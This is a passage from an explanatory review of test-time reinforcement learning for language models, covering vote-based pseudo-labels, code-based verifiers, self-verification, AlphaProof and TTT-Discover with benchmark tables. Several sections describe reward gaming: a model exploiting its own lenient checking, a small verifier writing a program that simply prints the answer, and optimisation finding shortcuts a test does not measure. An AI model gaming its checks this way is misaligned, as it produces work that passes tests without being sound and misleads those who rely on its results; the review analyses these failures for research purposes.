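| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard has its clearest advantage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of that advantage comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 24.1% and plain TTRL scored 15.6%, a difference of about two and a half questions. TTRL-Guard is nearly level with SCOPE on Qwen3-4B, and it does not lead on the Llama model, where degraded questions were most common.

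Scores from different papers are much harder to compare, because a change of setup can affect them as much as a new method does. On Qwen3-4B, plain TTRL scored 89.1% on MATH-500, 36.7% on AIME 2024 and 71.4% on AMC in Lin and colleagues' tests. TTVS scored 90.3%, 36.7% and 71.1% in its own paper, where plain TTRL scored 4 to 10 points lower.

Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 is a better basis for comparison. Four papers report it, and their scores for plain TTRL are nearly the same:

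| Method | Before training | Plain TTRL | New method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TTRL | 29.1% | 46.7% | 55.8% | +9.1 |
| SCOPE | 26.5% | 47.1% | 52.7% | +5.6 |
| TTVS | 26.9% | 46.7% | 50.0% | +3.3 |
| CoRE | 24.3% | 46.7% | 42.8% | −3.9 |

SR-TTRL, the only one of the four methods that does not use the vote counts, ranks first. But the setups still differ, since TTVS takes its votes from 32 responses and CoRE from 64. The best and worst methods are also only about four questions apart.

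## Checking answers by means other than the vote

Weighting votes by confidence, or asking a model to compare its own answers, still relies on the model's judgement. A check such as running a program can contradict that judgement, because the result doesn't depend on how many responses agree on an answer.

If 60 of 64 responses share a wrong answer and the other 4 are right, a majority vote rewards the 60. A perfect check rewards only the 4, as gold rewards would, so the update makes the right answer more likely even though the model strongly favours the wrong one.

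A check can't supply a right answer that no response contains. If all 64 responses fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

### Turning a response into code

Liao and colleagues added a check of this kind to TTRL and called the result T³RL. For each response, the method works as follows:

1. It extracts the final answer.
2. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and the response and writes a short Python program to compute the answer.
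3. A Python interpreter runs the program.
4. The response passes if the program's output matches its answer.

Responses that fail still vote, but those that pass count for more:

w_i = ω if response i passes, and 1 otherwise

The answer with the largest total weight becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of the training is the same as in TTRL. A weight of ω = 5 gave the largest gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With that weight and a perfect check, 11 correct responses out of 64 would outvote the other 53 by 55 votes to 53, even if those 53 all gave the same wrong answer.

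The real check was much less reliable. The usual verifier, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, classified 73% to 75% of responses correctly. It passed between 41% and 59% of the right responses. Fewer than 40% of the responses it passed were right, partly because wrong responses were much more common. These figures imply that it passed roughly a fifth of the wrong responses.

If half the right responses and a fifth of the wrong ones pass, a right response counts for 3 votes on average and a wrong one for 1.8. The right answer then needs about 60% as many responses as the wrong one to win, so 11 right responses could outvote 18 wrong ones but not 53. In practice, the method is better at settling fairly close votes than at overturning large majorities. Because the check is unreliable, ignoring every response that failed it also worked less well than giving each of them one vote.

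### Label changes and gains

The weighted vote produced a different label from the plain vote on 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. These percentages include any changes from a right label to a wrong one.

The final accuracies with TTRL and T³RL were, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
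| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

T³RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 comparisons, although most of the differences were small. Liao and colleagues took TTRL's scores from the original paper where they could, so a difference in setup could account for part of the advantage.

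They conclude that harder questions benefit more, and their headline figure is a 31.6% relative improvement on AIME 2024, which is 5 percentage points, or one and a half questions. On the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, from easiest to hardest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2, 0.2, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0 points over TTRL. The check hardly helped on the two easiest levels, where TTRL already scored 95% and 88%, but the gain in points did not grow with difficulty from level 3 upwards.

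Running the code accounted for about half of the gain over TTRL on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL, 18.3% when the verifier judged responses without running any code, and 20.8% with the full method. The verifier itself scored only 1.7% on the exam, so it probably didn't improve the other model by supplying better mathematics.

On the same exam, a weighted vote over 16 responses from the unchanged model also scored 20.8%, so training did no better than checking and voting. However, the vote used 59 times as many tokens per question as the trained model. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 74.6%, compared with 65.5% for the weighted vote.

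### When the code repeats the mistake

If a verifier translates a response's reasoning into code, running the code can expose arithmetic mistakes but not a misreading of the problem. Suppose a bag holds three red balls and five blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. The probability that both are red is 3/8 × 2/7, or 3/28. A response that treats the first ball as if it had been put back multiplies 3/8 by 3/8 and gets 9/64. The program translated from this reasoning also prints 9/64, so the response passes.

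To prevent this, the verifier is instructed not to assume that the response is correct, and to compute the answer directly from the question where possible. A verifier that does so can catch the misreading, unless it misreads the question in the same way. If most responses share a misconception, the verifier may well share it too, and the check would then add weight to the majority's wrong answer.

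Small verifiers often did not follow their instructions. Liao and colleagues show a program written by a verifier with half a billion parameters for a puzzle about a grid of filled and empty squares. The task is to count the starting arrangements that lead to a grid with only the centre square filled. The program consists of several lines of comments and one command that prints 1, which is the answer in the response, so the output matches and the response passes.

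That answer is wrong. According to the program's comments, the centre must have exactly three filled neighbours. Rotating any such arrangement by 90 degrees gives a different valid one, so there can't be exactly one. With this verifier, T³RL did worse than plain TTRL on all three benchmarks, scoring 32.0% on MATH-500 compared with 34.6% for TTRL.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has two characters, and each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The verifier translates a proposed solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checks whether they are consistent. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TTRL lowered accuracy on separate puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. These puzzles are easy to translate in full, so the check is less likely to miss an error than on competition problems, which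 are often harder to express as code.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

Even without an outside tool, checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. In the number game Countdown, a player has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 25 + 4 × 6. The player has to search for this expression but can check it with one multiplication and one addition.

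He and colleagues used this game to test self-verification. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed solutions, then judged whether each one was correct in response to a second prompt. Its yes-or-no answer became the reward. On 1,000 separate puzzles, both models became more accurate with this reward than with whole-response entropy.

Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own leniency as a checker. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the gold reward kept rising. They take the recovery as a sign that the model was learning to solve the puzzles.

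A reward accuracy just above 0.5 is modest for a yes-or-no judgement. Reward accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at checking. If the model accepted every solution, its reward accuracy would equal the share of correct solutions, and would rise as it solved more puzzles. The rising gold reward is better evidence of progress.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the model still does the checking and can repeat its own errors, so the method lies between an internal signal and an external check. The results depended on how well the model followed the checking prompt, and models already trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to its wording. For Countdown, He and colleagues computed the gold reward with a short program that evaluates the expression exactly.

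### Training on easier versions of a theorem

Formal proof is a much stricter check. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This makes it difficult to train on one hard theorem, because every attempt may fail and receive no reward. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, addressed this by also training on easier and related theorems. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, combines a 3-billion-parameter network that proposes proof steps with a search through possible proofs.

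For problems that the search alone can't solve, AlphaProof trains further at test time:

1. A language model writes variants of the target theorem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results.
2. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.
3. A copy of the network tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants.
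4. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, and the program discards failed attempts.
5. The cycle continues until AlphaProof proves the target or runs out of time.

Hubert and colleagues also call this method test-time reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use a vote. A wrong argument gets no reward, however often the model produces it. Solving an easy variant can teach the model a technique it needs for the target problem.

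They tested the system on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Compute is measured in time on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning:

| Method | Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
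| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of trying for longer. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal.

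LADDER, by Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), uses a similar approach for integrals. Hubert and colleagues describe it as repeatedly simplifying an integration problem and checking the answers to the variants numerically. In general, a program can test a proposed antiderivative F of a function f by comparing F(b) − F(a) with a numerical estimate of the area under f between a and b.

A numerical test of this kind takes little compute but is weaker than a proof. For example, the integral of f(x) = 2x is x², but the wrong answer x³ also gives the correct area of 1 between 0 and 1. Between 0 and 2, the area is 4 and x³ gives 8, so the test rejects it. Testing on a single interval can therefore miss a wrong answer, although testing on a few random ones would almost always reveal it.

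### Searching for one very good solution

Some problems don't need easier variants because a check can measure partial progress. For example, a program that runs in 1,900 microseconds is better than one that takes 2,000, even if neither sets a record. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a model on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, aims to find one excellent solution, whatever the average quality of the others.

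The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, far more than the models in most research on test-time reinforcement learning. Each run has 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, and trains a small adapter while the original weights stay fixed. A run costs about $500.

The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. Instead of starting from nothing, most attempts start from an earlier solution. The program favours solutions that score well or have led to a high score, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The training objective also puts extra weight on the best attempts. If R is the reward of an attempt, its advantage, apart from a penalty on drift, is

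A = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. The program adjusts β during training because a large value makes early training unstable and a small value provides almost no training signal later.

The results below include a comparison in which the unchanged model made 25,600 independent attempts, the same number as in a full run:

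| Problem | Previous best | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.380906 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | 1.51004 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | 0.9344 |
| Matrix program on an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | 1,161 | 5,390 |
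| AtCoder programming contest 39 (points) | 566,997 | 567,062 | 554,171 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (score) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The first three rows are bounds on mathematical constants. The model writes code that constructs a function, and evaluating the function gives the bound it establishes. TTT-Discover set records on two of the three, but on the Erdős problem the unchanged model also beat the previous record, so the record alone doesn't show that training was necessary. The contest win was very narrow, and TTT-Discover started from an existing program that would have placed fifth.

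The clearest evidence about training comes from the matrix program, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Weight updates | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Ordinary average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Full objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions provided most of the improvement, and training without reuse hardly helped. With reuse, the full objective reduced the time by another 42%, enough to beat the best human entry. These results come from single runs on one problem, but the differences are large.

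Updating a model of this size takes a lot of compute. A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes to a solution. The much larger model that writes the solutions doesn't need to be trained.

### What a check leaves out

Even a perfect proof checker only establishes that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not match the original question. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translation system correctly formalized 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems on the first attempt. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the result is still a valid exercise. But a proof of the wrong statement doesn't answer the original question, so experts translated the competition problems by hand.

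Tests with numerical limits leave more room for unwanted solutions. TTT-Discover's matrix program stores some intermediate values at lower precision to save time. The organisers of the original competition confirmed that the rules allowed this, but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full-scale use. Optimising against a test tends to find such shortcuts, because sacrificing something the test doesn't measure doesn't lower the score.

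The single-cell result has a similar weakness. The winning program includes steps that directly optimise the benchmark's score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a better score doesn't guarantee biological validity, and an outside reviewer asked for tests on biologically relevant tasks. The score here is an indirect measure of what researchers want, so a solution can pass every test and still be of little use.

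A method also needs a check that gives a useful signal with a practical amount of compute. TTT-Discover works only with continuous scores and leaves tasks with rare or yes-or-no rewards to future work. AlphaProof can learn from yes-or-no results, but needs a large supply of related theorems and up to hundreds of TPU days per problem.

Many tasks have no such check. Yang and colleagues give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with software as examples, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality can depend on context or long-term effects. Trained reward models and language-model judges can score this kind of work, but their scores only approximate what people want, and training can raise the score without improving the work.
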